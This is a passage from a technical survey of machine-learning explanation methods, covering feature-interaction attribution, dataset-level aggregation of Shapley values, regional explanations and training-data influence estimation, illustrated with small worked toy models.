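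Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ

with the second derivative taken at x′ + αβ(x − x′), and α and β running from 0 to 1. All the entries add up to f(x) − f(x′). But Model A shows a drawback: x2 gets a main effect of 1/2 although it has no effect alone, and the interaction gets only 1 of its 2 units. The method also fails on networks made of straight-line pieces, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, unless the user replaces the corners with smooth curves.

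### What an interaction score leaves out

The same interaction score can describe opposite behaviour. An example from Oh compares an OR function when both inputs are on with an AND function when only the first is on. If each input is on half the time, the interaction is −1/4 in both cases. In the OR case, the first input is redundant because the second alone is enough, while in the AND case the first cannot turn the output on because the second is off.

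Oh separates the OR case from the AND case by looking at what the other features do on their own. The second input raises the expected output by 1/4 in the OR case and lowers it by 1/4 in the AND case. The method labels each feature of a prediction as inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant, gated or reversed. In tests with known answers, interaction values alone never distinguished redundant features from gated ones, while the labels were right about 75% of the time. On real data, about half of the feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values got different labels.

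Applying the same rules to Shapley interaction values worked about as well, so the labels don't require a new way to measure interactions. Dedicated indices were slightly better at finding which features interact.

### Long inputs and sparse interactions

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of features in each interaction. A hundred features have 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million sets of five. Most practical methods therefore rely on finding groups of interactions they can ignore.

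*Meta-ANOVA* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) rules out many possible interactions at once by checking whether the rate at which the output changes with a feature depends on the other features. In Model A, the output always changes at a rate of 1 with x1, so no interaction can include x1. The same check works for pairs and larger sets of features. If a set's interaction effect doesn't vary with the other features, no larger interaction can contain that set.

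A prompt for a language model can have a thousand words. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, rely on the finding that only a few interactions have much influence and that these usually involve fewer than five words. They treat each word as either kept or masked, and write the model's output as a weighted sum of terms, one for each set of words. Each term is +1 or −1, depending on whether the number of masked words in the set is even or odd. Model A already has this form if +1 and −1 stand for kept and masked, with a weight of 1 on {x1} and 2 on {x2, x3}. SPEX finds the large weights without trying every set:

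1. It runs the model on carefully chosen masks that sort the weights into groups and reveal only each group's total.
2. It repeats this with shifted masks, which flip the signs of some weights. If a group contains just one large weight, the pattern of flips identifies its set of words. An error-correcting code, of the kind used in digital communications, makes this work despite noise from the small weights.
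3. It subtracts the weights it has found, which may leave other groups with a single large weight, and continues until it finds no more.

Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness as R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the explanation predicts across 10,000 random masks, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Task and input length | SPEX | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 |
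| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions on a passage, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Questions on several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

SPEX beats LIME at every input length but leaves about half of the variation unexplained on the passage questions. On inputs short enough for older interaction methods, the best of those methods did about as well as SPEX. These figures describe the model's behaviour on text with around half of the words removed at random, which may differ from its behaviour on small edits to the original.

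The number of model runs is a serious drawback. With the settings used for the table, SPEX needs about 28,000 runs for an input with 37 to 92 features and 43,000 for one with 974 to 1,992.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same faithfulness with about a tenth of the runs. It uses the fact that interactions in language models are usually hierarchical. When a set of words had one of the largest weights, more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one of its words did too. Boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, learn this kind of structure well. ProxySPEX trains such trees to predict the language model's output from the mask, then calculates the weights from the trees; about 200 weights are enough.

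For 100 features, Butler and colleagues estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs, while their experiments with ProxySPEX correspond to 1,300 to 5,300 runs. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear explanation. It does worse when large interactions have no smaller ones inside them. Model A's 2·x2·x3 is such a case, because splitting on x2 or x3 alone doesn't improve a tree's predictions.

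### Faster computation in 2026

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also train trees to imitate the model, but their method, ProxySHAP, computes the interaction scores directly from the leaves. This avoids ProxySPEX's exponential growth in computation time with tree depth. ProxySHAP can then correct for the trees' mistakes by estimating the interactions in the part of the model's output that the trees failed to predict.

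ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the main regression-based method in tests on 54 datasets. Many of the models it explained were boosted trees, which favours a tree-based imitation, but its errors were also lower on neural networks. For interactions of k features out of n, Thies and colleagues recommend the correction when n is below 30 or the number of model runs is far greater than n^(k−1). Otherwise, it can add more error through noise than it removes.

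Kim and Lee speed up the exact computation of Faith-Shap scores. The weights in the Faith-Shap formula depend only on the sizes of the feature sets, so their algorithm can go through the features one at a time while keeping track of two counts. It takes less than 10 seconds for 20 features, a size at which the existing programs they compared it with failed. The user still has to obtain the model's output for every feature set, which for a large language model would take far more computation than the algorithm itself.

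### Evidence that the interactions are useful

Faithfulness to the model doesn't guarantee that anyone can use the result. In November 2026, Sanchez and Yu graded iterative random forests and SPEX on their five tiers of evidence, called TRUST:

| Tier | Requirement | Iterative random forests | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accurate model, faithful explanation, relevant to its audience | Robust | Partial |
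| 2 | Independent experts can review the results at scale | Partial | Partial |
| 3 | Results are stable and mean the same to different readers | Robust | Unaddressed |
| 4 | Works across many datasets and settings | Partial | Partial |
| 5 | New experiments confirm its predictions | Robust | Unaddressed |

The difference is mostly in what people can do with the output. A rule such as "active when Krüppel, Giant and Zelda are all abundant" uses terms biologists share, and they can test it. Sanchez and Yu find that combinations of words are harder to interpret. For the questions on several articles, Kang and colleagues compared SPEX's interactions with the sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer. The overlap was greater than for other interaction methods, but the annotators had not said how the sentences combine. SPEX also has no experiment comparable to silencing a gene.

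Yu co-authored both methods, and the development of iterative random forests inspired the tiers, so that method's high grades are not surprising. If we take "new experiments" literally, only the heart study supports its top grade on tier 5, because the fruit-fly results matched earlier findings. The low grades for SPEX are more persuasive, since Yu had no obvious reason to mark down her own work.

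An explanation of a language model should be easier to test than one in biology, because anyone can edit the prompt and rerun the model. Kang and colleagues ran a partial test of this kind on a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. A small Llama model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. The puzzle's final sentence says that pulling the lever might cause strain, which is another reason not to pull it, yet SPEX gave negative weights to many of the words in that sentence. Removing the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This was a single prompt, and the edit tested the whole sentence rather than any particular interaction within it.

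## Moving between single predictions and the whole dataset

For some scores, averaging the explanations of single predictions gives exactly the dataset-level explanation. But if a hospital computes Shapley values for every patient and averages them in the usual way, all three features of Model A get the same importance, while permutation importance and Shapley effects both rank x2 and x3 above x1.

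### Averaging Shapley values

Analysts usually summarize a feature's Shapley values across a dataset by their mean absolute value, which they compute by dropping the signs and averaging over all records. The SHAP software ranks features this way by default. *φ-Table* (2025) calls such rankings the common format for dataset-level reports and notes that they leave out direction, uncertainty and stability.

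In Model A, the Shapley value of x1 is x1 itself, and the Shapley values of x2 and x3 are both x2·x3. These are always +1 or −1, which gives the following summaries:

| Dataset-level summary | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Shapley value, signs kept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley effects | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The zeros in the top row would appear for any model with independent features. By the additivity axiom, the average of a feature's Shapley values over the records is its Shapley value in the averaged game. When the features are independent, the restricted model F_S has the same average whichever features are known, so each feature adds nothing to the averaged game and its average Shapley value is zero.

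Because of additivity, prediction-level scores do average to a dataset-level score if the dataset-level game is the average of the games for the single records. SAGE meets this condition because its loss is averaged over records. At (1, 1, 1), dividing the reduction in squared error among Model A's features gives 11/3, 8/3 and 8/3. At (1, 1, −1), it gives −5/3, 4/3 and 4/3. The score for x1 is negative there because knowing only that x1 = 1 moves the prediction away from the correct answer of −1. Each pattern holds for half of the eight inputs, so the averages are 1, 2 and 2, which are the SAGE scores.

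The ordinary Shapley values of the output don't average to the Shapley effects in this way, but we can work out when their squares do. As before, the Shapley value splits each effect f_S equally among its |S| features. With independent features, squaring that share divides the variance by |S|², while the Shapley effect divides it only by |S|:

mean of φ_i² = Σ Var(f_S) / |S|²

Shapley effect of i = Σ Var(f_S) / |S|

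Both sums run over the sets S that contain i. The sums are equal exactly when feature i has no interactions. In Model A, the interaction has variance 4, so x2 gets 4/4 = 1 from the squares and 4/2 = 2 as its Shapley effect.

Even without interactions, averaging absolute Shapley values can rank features differently from averaging their squares, which gives the variance. Suppose one feature raises or lowers a risk score by 1 point with equal chance, while another adds 20 points for 1% of patients. The first feature has a mean absolute Shapley value of 1 and the second about 0.4, but their variances are 1 and about 4.

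### One decomposition for both levels

Dataset-level and prediction-level explanations can come from the same set of effects. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, use the decomposition into main effects and interaction effects described earlier, with marginal filling-in. They prove that a feature's partial dependence curve is the constant term plus its main effect, and that its Shapley value is its main effect plus an equal share of each interaction it belongs to. Both results hold even when the features are correlated.

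Showing a feature's main effect and interactions separately can reveal effects that cancel out in its Shapley value. Hiabu and colleagues give the example f = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.3. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7, the main effect of x1 is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its Shapley value is zero even though x1 clearly affects the output.

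Such cancelling also lowers the mean absolute Shapley value. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each effect before adding them up. In Model A this changes nothing, because each feature has only one effect. Their other suggestion, reporting a separate importance score for each effect, works better here and gives 1 for x1 and 2 for the pair x2 and x3. In a model of hourly bike rentals, they found that working day had no main effect but interacted strongly with the hour. On working days, people rented more bikes in the morning and fewer around noon than on other days.

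Because there are so many possible interactions, exact calculation is practical only for models whose interactions each involve few features, such as sums of shallow decision trees.

### Dropping features with low averages

Scientists often discard features whose mean absolute Shapley value is close to zero. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that this can be a mistake even when the value is exactly zero. In their example, the values of two features always lie on a ring, and the model's output varies with both. Marginal filling-in also evaluates the model away from the ring, where no data exist. They chose the model's outputs there to make one feature's Shapley value zero at every point on the ring.

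To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that the average also covers these unreal combinations. If a feature's Shapley value is zero on all of them, the model doesn't depend on that feature. The guarantee is weaker for small non-zero values. If the output lies between 0 and 1, there are d features, and the feature's mean absolute Shapley value on shuffled data is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²·ε.

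This bound is loose. Always answering 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.25, so with 20 features the guarantee improves on that only if ε is below about 0.0006. The error is also an average over shuffled records, and could be larger on real ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for selecting features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites counterexamples by Fryer and colleagues which show that a score can satisfy the Shapley axioms and still be unsuitable for selecting features.

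### Showing developers more than one average

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, a study by researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, interviewed ten developers who used interpretability tools. All ten ranked features by mean absolute scores somewhere in their work, though some knew that this can hide rare features with large effects. The researchers then showed seven of them the usual ranking, followed by rankings based on three other statistics:

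- **Range:** the feature's highest score minus its lowest, which reveals features that matter greatly to at least a few records.
- **Typical range:** the 95th percentile of the scores minus the 5th, which is less sensitive to outliers.
- **Frequency in the top three:** the share of records for which the feature has one of the three largest scores.

A feature's rank could change a lot depending on the measure used. In a model that used US census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute score but second by range, because of a few extreme values. Capital gain had a higher mean absolute score than weekly working hours (0.73 against 0.43), but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours.

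Five of the seven developers investigated features whose rank changed from one list to another. While following up a ranking by frequency, one developer noticed a group of patients with diastolic blood pressure readings below 20, which were probably missing or mistyped values. Participants also became less certain that they understood the model. The researchers had hoped for this, because the single ranking had made participants overconfident. The main complaint was that comparing several rankings would take too long.

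Okeson and colleagues did not measure whether the developers' new understanding was more accurate. Everyone also saw the single ranking first, so some of the change may have come from looking at the same model twice.

### Averages over a language model's internal features

Averaging Shapley values with their signs can be worse than averaging their absolute values. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. They trained classifiers to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, then computed Shapley values for the classifiers. To check these values, they switched off features in GPT-2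 and measured how its score for "wonderful" relative to "awful" changed.

A test on 100 sentences compared each sentence's own scores with scores averaged over 2,000 sentences, counting only features that were active in the sentence. For a linear classifier, the correlation with the direction of the measured effects was 0.14 for the sentence's own scores and −0.31 for the averages. For a small neural classifier, the correlations were 0.09 and −0.44. The averages ranked effects by size better for the neural classifier, with a correlation of 0.37 against 0.08 for the sentence's own scores. This difference was not statistically significant for the linear classifier.

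The loss of direction follows from the zeros in Model A's table. For the linear classifier, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its means in the 2,000 sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so this difference is mostly sampling noise, and its sign means little. The sentence's own scores kept some information about direction, but their correlations of 0.09 and 0.14 are also weak. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested only one model, one layer and one task.

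### Credit for features a prediction never used

A prediction-level score can also contain too much of the rest of the dataset. Amoukou and Brunel show this with a model that switches between two formulas:

f = x1 + x2 if x6 ≤ 0

f = x3 + x4 if x6 > 0

The six features are independent, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and x5 has no effect. The sign of x6 determines which formula the model uses, and when x6 is negative, that formula contains only x1 and x2. Yet x3 usually gets a nonzero Shapley value for such a record. In half of the possible orders for revealing the features, x3 comes before x6. At that point x6 still has an even chance of being positive, so learning x3 moves the expected output by x3/2. In the other half, x6 is already known and x3 adds nothing. The average is x3/4, and by the same reasoning x1 gets 3·x1/4. If x1 is 0.2 and x3 is 0.9, their scores are 0.15 and 0.225,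 so x3 ranks higher even though the formula doesn't use it.

Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version for models that divide the input space into boxes and apply a different linear formula in each, assuming the features are independent. A feature's Shapley value is then a sum of terms from all the boxes, including those that don't contain the record. They also extend this conclusion to piecewise linear neural networks, though the regions of such a network are rarely boxes.

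They go too far in treating this as a basic failure of SHAP. Someone who doesn't yet know x6 learns something about the output from x3, and SHAP measures that. A feature that appears nowhere in the model, such as x5, still gets zero. But SHAP would mislead a patient who wants to know which of her measurements went into her score. *VARSHAP* (2025) similarly warns that SHAP scores can reflect average effects and mislead about groups of patients whom a factor affects differently.

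### R-LOCO

To remedy this, Amoukou and Brunel apply a dataset-level score to groups of similar records. Their method, R-LOCO (regional LOCO), works as follows:

1. Train the models that LOCO needs, but keep a separate list for every record of how much its loss grows without each feature.
2. Use a standard clustering algorithm to group records with similar lists.
3. Average the lists within each group. These averages are the explanation for every record in the group.
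4. Assign a new record to the group whose members have the closest feature values, and give it that group's averages.

In the threshold model, the average list of feature scores under squared error is (1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0, 1/3) for records with x6 ≤ 0 and (0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3) for the others. If a group lies entirely on one side of the threshold, the scores of x1 to x5 depend only on the formula for that side. Any records from the other side shift the scores in proportion to their share of the group.

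Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on the threshold model and two harder ones, over 50 runs. The table shows what share of the features used in a prediction each method placed at the top of its ranking, leaving out switching features such as x6:

| Method | Linear formulas | Curved formulas | Formulas with products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
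| LOCO on the whole dataset | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

The 41% for SHAP is hard to reconcile with the formulas above. They give x1 and x2 three times the weight of x3 and x4, so exact Shapley values should fill about 80% of the top two places with features used in the prediction. R-LOCO would still be ahead on this model, but by much less. The gap between R-LOCO's results with and without the true regions shows how much those results depend on the clustering.

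The correct explanations are unknown for real data, so Amoukou and Brunel set the top-ranked features to zero and measured how much worse the predictions became. On a diabetes dataset, zeroing the features R-LOCO ranked highest worsened the predictions most. On a California dataset, this was also true for the top three features, but another regional method was slightly ahead after that. The test is rough because zero may be an unrealistic value for some features. On the California data, R-LOCO took about 34 seconds to prepare and 0.03 seconds to explain the test records, while SHAP took 21 seconds in total, so R-LOCO saves time only if the user needs many explanations.

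Model A shows a weakness of R-LOCO. Removing x1 increases the squared error by 1 on every record, and removing x2 or x3 increases it by 4, so the method has no basis for forming groups and returns the ordinary LOCO scores. These scores are correct, but they don't show that the direction of x2's effect depends on x3. Amoukou and Brunel describe the same problem in a similar model and suggest adding signed changes in the prediction to each record's list before clustering.

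### Other ways to split the data

R-LOCO is one of several regional explanation methods, which describe the model separately in different parts of the data. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) call the problem these methods address aggregation bias. When features interact, an average may resemble none of the individual cases, as in the flat partial dependence plot for x2 in Model A.

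Splitting the records by the value of x3 removes this problem. The model becomes x1 + 2·x2 in one half and x1 − 2·x2 in the other, and neither formula has an interaction. Within each half, the mean squared Shapley values of x1 and x2 are 1 and 4, the same as their Shapley effects. The feature x3 is constant within each half and scores zero there, so an analyst has to report the split as well as the scores.

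The methods differ mainly in what they try to make similar within a region:

| Method | Aim within each region |
|---|---|
| Clustering of individual curves | Similar slopes for one feature |
| Two earlier decision-tree methods | Weak correlations in one, nearly linear behaviour in the other |
| REPID | Few interactions with one chosen feature |
| GADGET | Few interactions among several chosen features |
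| FDT | Agreement between different explanation methods |
| R-LOCO | Similar increases in loss when a feature is missing |

Herbinger and colleagues report that, in their earlier work, clustering the curves could mislead. Their REPID method produces a different set of regions for each feature, which makes the results hard to combine. They designed GADGET to find one set of regions for several features, using partial dependence, ALE or Shapley values. Its regions come from simple splits such as "working day or not", which are easier to understand than membership of an R-LOCO cluster. However, Amoukou and Brunel show that a decision tree fitted to their R-LOCO clusters can recover the split on x6.

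In Amoukou and Brunel's diabetes test, clustering records by their Shapley values and averaging the values within each cluster did no better than using each record's own values.

### When the dataset-level problem is easier

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove that, for some explanations with mathematical guarantees, explaining a whole dataset takes less computation than explaining one prediction. They study sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that, when held fixed, keep the prediction unchanged with at least a chosen probability δ while the other features vary. The dataset-level version averages this probability over all inputs.

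A small model shows why averaging helps. It outputs 1 if at least one of two features is 1, and each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal chance. For the input (0, 1), the output is 1:

| Features held fixed | Chance of the same output for (0, 1) | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| The first | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

For the single input, fixing the first feature lowers the probability, so with δ at 0.7 the empty set is sufficient but the larger set is not. Bassan and colleagues prove that the average over all inputs never falls when another feature is held fixed. At the dataset level, a simple procedure can therefore start with all the features fixed and repeatedly drop the one that lowers the average least, until dropping any other would take the average below δ. No smaller subset of the remaining features is then sufficient. For a single prediction,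 a smaller subset might still be sufficient, because dropping two features together might keep the probability at or above δ even if dropping either one alone would not.

The procedure runs in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) for decision trees with independent features. It also runs in polynomial time for any model that makes predictions efficiently, if a finite dataset is used in place of the distribution of inputs. The corresponding problem for a single prediction can't be solved in polynomial time, even for decision trees, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

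A model can have exponentially many of these minimal sets, and the procedure returns only one, which may not be the smallest. The dataset-level guarantee holds only on average, so a set that is sufficient 95% of the time across all loan applicants may still fail for a particular applicant.

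## Influential training points: definition and computation

The explanations so far use features of the input. A prediction also depends on the training points, and a user may want to know which of them mattered. One way to measure this is the leave-one-out effect of a training point, which is the change in the prediction when the model is retrained without that point.

Fit B, the least-squares line through the origin fitted to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), is easy to retrain because its slope is Σxy / Σx². At x = 1.2 the results are:

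| Training points | Slope | Prediction at x = 1.2 | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.64 | 1.97 | |
| Without (1, 1) | 1.69 | 2.03 | +0.06 |
| Without (2, 2) | 1.90 | 2.28 | +0.31 |
| Without (3, 6) | 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.77 |

### Influence, similarity and blame

The most influential point here, (3, 6), is the one farthest from the input x = 1.2, while the closest point, (1, 1), hardly affects the prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, compared two models that tell dogs from fish. In the first, which judged images by their pixel distance from the training images, distant training images had almost no influence. In the second, a neural network, influence was much less related to pixel distance, and some of the training images that most helped it recognize a fish were pictures of dogs.

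A training point can have high influence whether or not it is accurate. In Fit B, (3, 6) is the only accurate point if the true relationship is y = 2x and the only inaccurate one if it is y = x, but the leave-one-out effects are the same in both cases. To tell whether a point helped or harmed a prediction, we need the correct answer for that input, and then we can measure the point's effect on the loss instead of the output.

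Even a harmful point may be correct. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their data contained 24 children under ten, of whom three had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not, and the new model misclassified many children. For one of these errors, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. Those four records were correct. The model made the errors because the other 20 were missing, and records that aren't in the training data can't receive an influence score.

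### Deriving the influence function

Retraining a large model once for every training point would take too long, so the influence function estimates the effect from the trained model alone. Let L be the total training loss and ℓ the loss on the point of interest.

1. Give the point some extra weight ε, so that training minimizes L(w) + ε·ℓ(w). Setting ε to 0 gives the original fit, and setting it to −1 removes the point.
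2. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so L′(w) + ε·ℓ′(w) = 0. This holds for every ε, with w changing as ε changes.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to 0, which gives L″(w)·dw/dε + ℓ′(w) = 0.
4. Solve for the rate of change: dw/dε = −ℓ′(w) / L″(w).
5. Multiply by −1 to estimate the effect of removal: change in w ≈ ℓ′(w) / L″(w).

The second derivative L″ is the curvature, which measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change in w. With many parameters θ, the curvature becomes a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian, H. The estimated change in a prediction f is then

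∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ)

For Fit B, L″ is 28. The line passes 1.07 below (3, 6), so ℓ′ is −2·3·1.07 = −6.43. The estimated change in the slope from removing that point is −6.43/28 = −0.23, which lowers the prediction at 1.2 by 0.28, from 1.97 to 1.70. Retraining without the point gives 1.20, so the formula predicts the correct direction but underestimates the drop by almost two-thirds.

### Leverage

The formula is wrong because it keeps the curvature at 28. The point (3, 6) contributes 18 of that 28, so removing it leaves a curvature of 10. Dividing 6.43 by 10 gives 0.64, the actual drop in the slope.

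In a least-squares fit, a point's leverage is its share of the curvature, here h = x²/Σx². The true effect of removing the point is the formula's estimate divided by 1 − h.

| Point removed | Label minus prediction | Leverage | Formula | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.64 | 0.07 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| (2, 2) | −1.29 | 0.29 | 2.19 | 2.28 |
| (3, 6) | 1.07 | 0.64 | 1.70 | 1.20 |

Fit B misses (2, 2) by more than it misses (3, 6), but (3, 6) has more influence because it lies farther from the origin. In a linear model the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of points, so with plenty of data the error is usually negligible. Rare or extreme records, which are often the ones people ask about, can still have high leverage.

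The same derivation covers changes to a training point. If someone changes the label of (3, 6) from 6 to 3, the formula predicts a slope of exactly 1, which is correct because relabelling a point does not change the curvature of a least-squares fit. Koh and Liang used this version to attack a dog-and-fish classifier. For 57% of the test images it had classified correctly, making an invisible change to one of the 1,800 training images and retraining the top layer flipped the prediction.

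### From robust statistics to machine learning

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel used them in 1974 to study how sensitive an estimate is to individual observations. In 1977, Dennis Cook addressed the related problem of finding the observations that most affect a linear regression. Datasets at the time were small enough for exact answers. For example, Koh and Liang mention a 1980 study with 24 observations and 10 parameters.

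For n training points and p parameters, computing and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, which is infeasible for a network with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang instead approximate H⁻¹∇f well without forming the full Hessian, by repeatedly multiplying the Hessians of individual points' losses by vectors. Each multiplication takes about as long as computing one gradient. They compute the approximation only once per prediction, then score each training point by taking the dot product of the resulting vector with the point's own gradient.

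The influence estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the estimates for the 100 most influential training points had a correlation of 0.86 with the retraining results. However, each retraining started from the finished network instead of from scratch, which turned out to matter a great deal.

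### What the formula estimates for a neural network

The derivation assumes that training has reached the loss's only minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Neural networks usually have many minima, and developers often stop training early. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Practitioners therefore use damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, and replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation whose curvature is never negative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that these changes, introduced as numerical fixes, also change what the formula measures.

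Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divide the discrepancy between the formula and retraining into five parts:

- **Warm start:** the formula describes a minimum close to the current one, while training from scratch may end somewhere else.
- **Proximity:** damping penalizes any movement away from the current parameters.
- **Non-convergence:** if training stopped early, continuing it would change the model even with all the data in place.
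- **Linearization:** the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in weight, as in the 1.70 for Fit B.
- **Solver:** the program only approximates the multiplication by H⁻¹.

Across tasks with tables, images and text, they found that warm start, proximity and non-convergence accounted for most of the discrepancy in neural networks. They therefore looked for a question that the formula does answer, and called it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the set of parameters θ that minimizes

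(1/N) Σ D(new prediction, old prediction) − (1/N)·ℓ(θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ_old‖²

The sum runs over all N training points. D is a measure of distance that depends on the loss, and for squared error it is the squared difference. The objective pushes the network to do worse on one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. For Fit B without damping, this gives a slope of 1 and a prediction of 1.20, the same as retraining, because Fit B has one minimum and has reached it.

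For neural networks the answers differ widely. Bae and colleagues deleted random training images of handwritten digits and correlated the formula's estimates with three versions of the true effect on test loss:

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished network | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
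| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, the individual figures are noisy, but the last column clearly differs from the other two. Koh and Liang's 0.86 is well above every figure in the middle column, perhaps because they tested the most influential points instead of random ones.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), rather than the effect of retraining without an example, which is what people assume they estimate. The PBRF is good enough for an engineer looking for suspicious training examples, but an author who wants to know what a model would have written if her book had not been in the training data needs to know the effect of retraining.

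Her question is also ambiguous, because networks trained on the same data differ with their random starting parameters and the order of the examples. She could be asking how an average new model would behave without the book, or how this particular training run would have turned out without it. Measuring the average takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test of 50 training examples that used 50 random seeds. For each seed, one model was trained on the full data and 50 on reduced data, for a total of 2,550 runs.

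### Gradient similarity along training: TracIn

TracIn follows the training process instead of asking about a minimum. When a training step uses example z with learning rate η, it changes the loss on a query (the prediction we want to explain) by an amount that depends on how well the two gradients line up. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up these changes:

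TracIn(z, query) = Σ η_t · ∇ℓ(query, θ_t)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z, θ_t)

The ideal version covers every training step that used z. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that this version unrealistically assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time. The practical version uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) explains that the practical version assumes training uses each example once between checkpoints.

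TracIn ignores curvature, so it doesn't account for how later training changes the effect of each push. After Fit B has converged, (3, 6) still pushes the slope up with a strength of 6.43, while (1, 1) and (2, 2) push it down with strengths of 1.29 and 5.14. These pushes cancel, so the line doesn't move. With a constant learning rate, TracIn would keep adding to all three scores as training continued, even though the leave-one-out effects had stopped changing.

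Curvature also affects which examples appear helpful. When Koh and Liang left the Hessian out of their formula for a model that distinguishes 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful and every other image appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative. With the Hessian included, many images with the same label were harmful.

### Random projections: TRAK and TrackStar

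The gradient of a large network is too long to store for every training example. TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced, compresses it:

1. Approximate the network by a linear function of its parameters. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose input features are the original network's gradients.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.
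3. Apply a standard leave-one-out formula for logistic regression to the shortened gradients.
4. Average the results over several models, each trained on a random part of the data.
5. Set small scores to zero, since most predictions depend on few examples.

The formula in the third step normally contains a leverage correction like the one for Fit B. Park and colleagues leave it out because it made little difference in their tests. TRAK keeps some information about curvature through the dot products among the shortened gradients, but none about the order in which training happened.

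TrackStar, a later method for language models, also shortens gradients. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), it estimates curvature from correlations among the shortened gradients of both training examples and queries, in one pass over the data. It then rescales the gradients to the same magnitude so that a few unusually large ones don't dominate. Rescaling also removes real information. Fit B has one parameter, so every rescaled gradient is +1 or −1, and the three points would tie. Such scores may be good for searching, but they don't estimate the size of a leave-one-out effect.

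### Factored curvature: EK-FAC

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces this part with two matrices of a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes the gradients at its outputs. This approximation treats the inputs and output gradients as unrelated and ignores curvature that links one layer to another. EK-FAC makes another pass over the training data to correct the amount of curvature in each direction.

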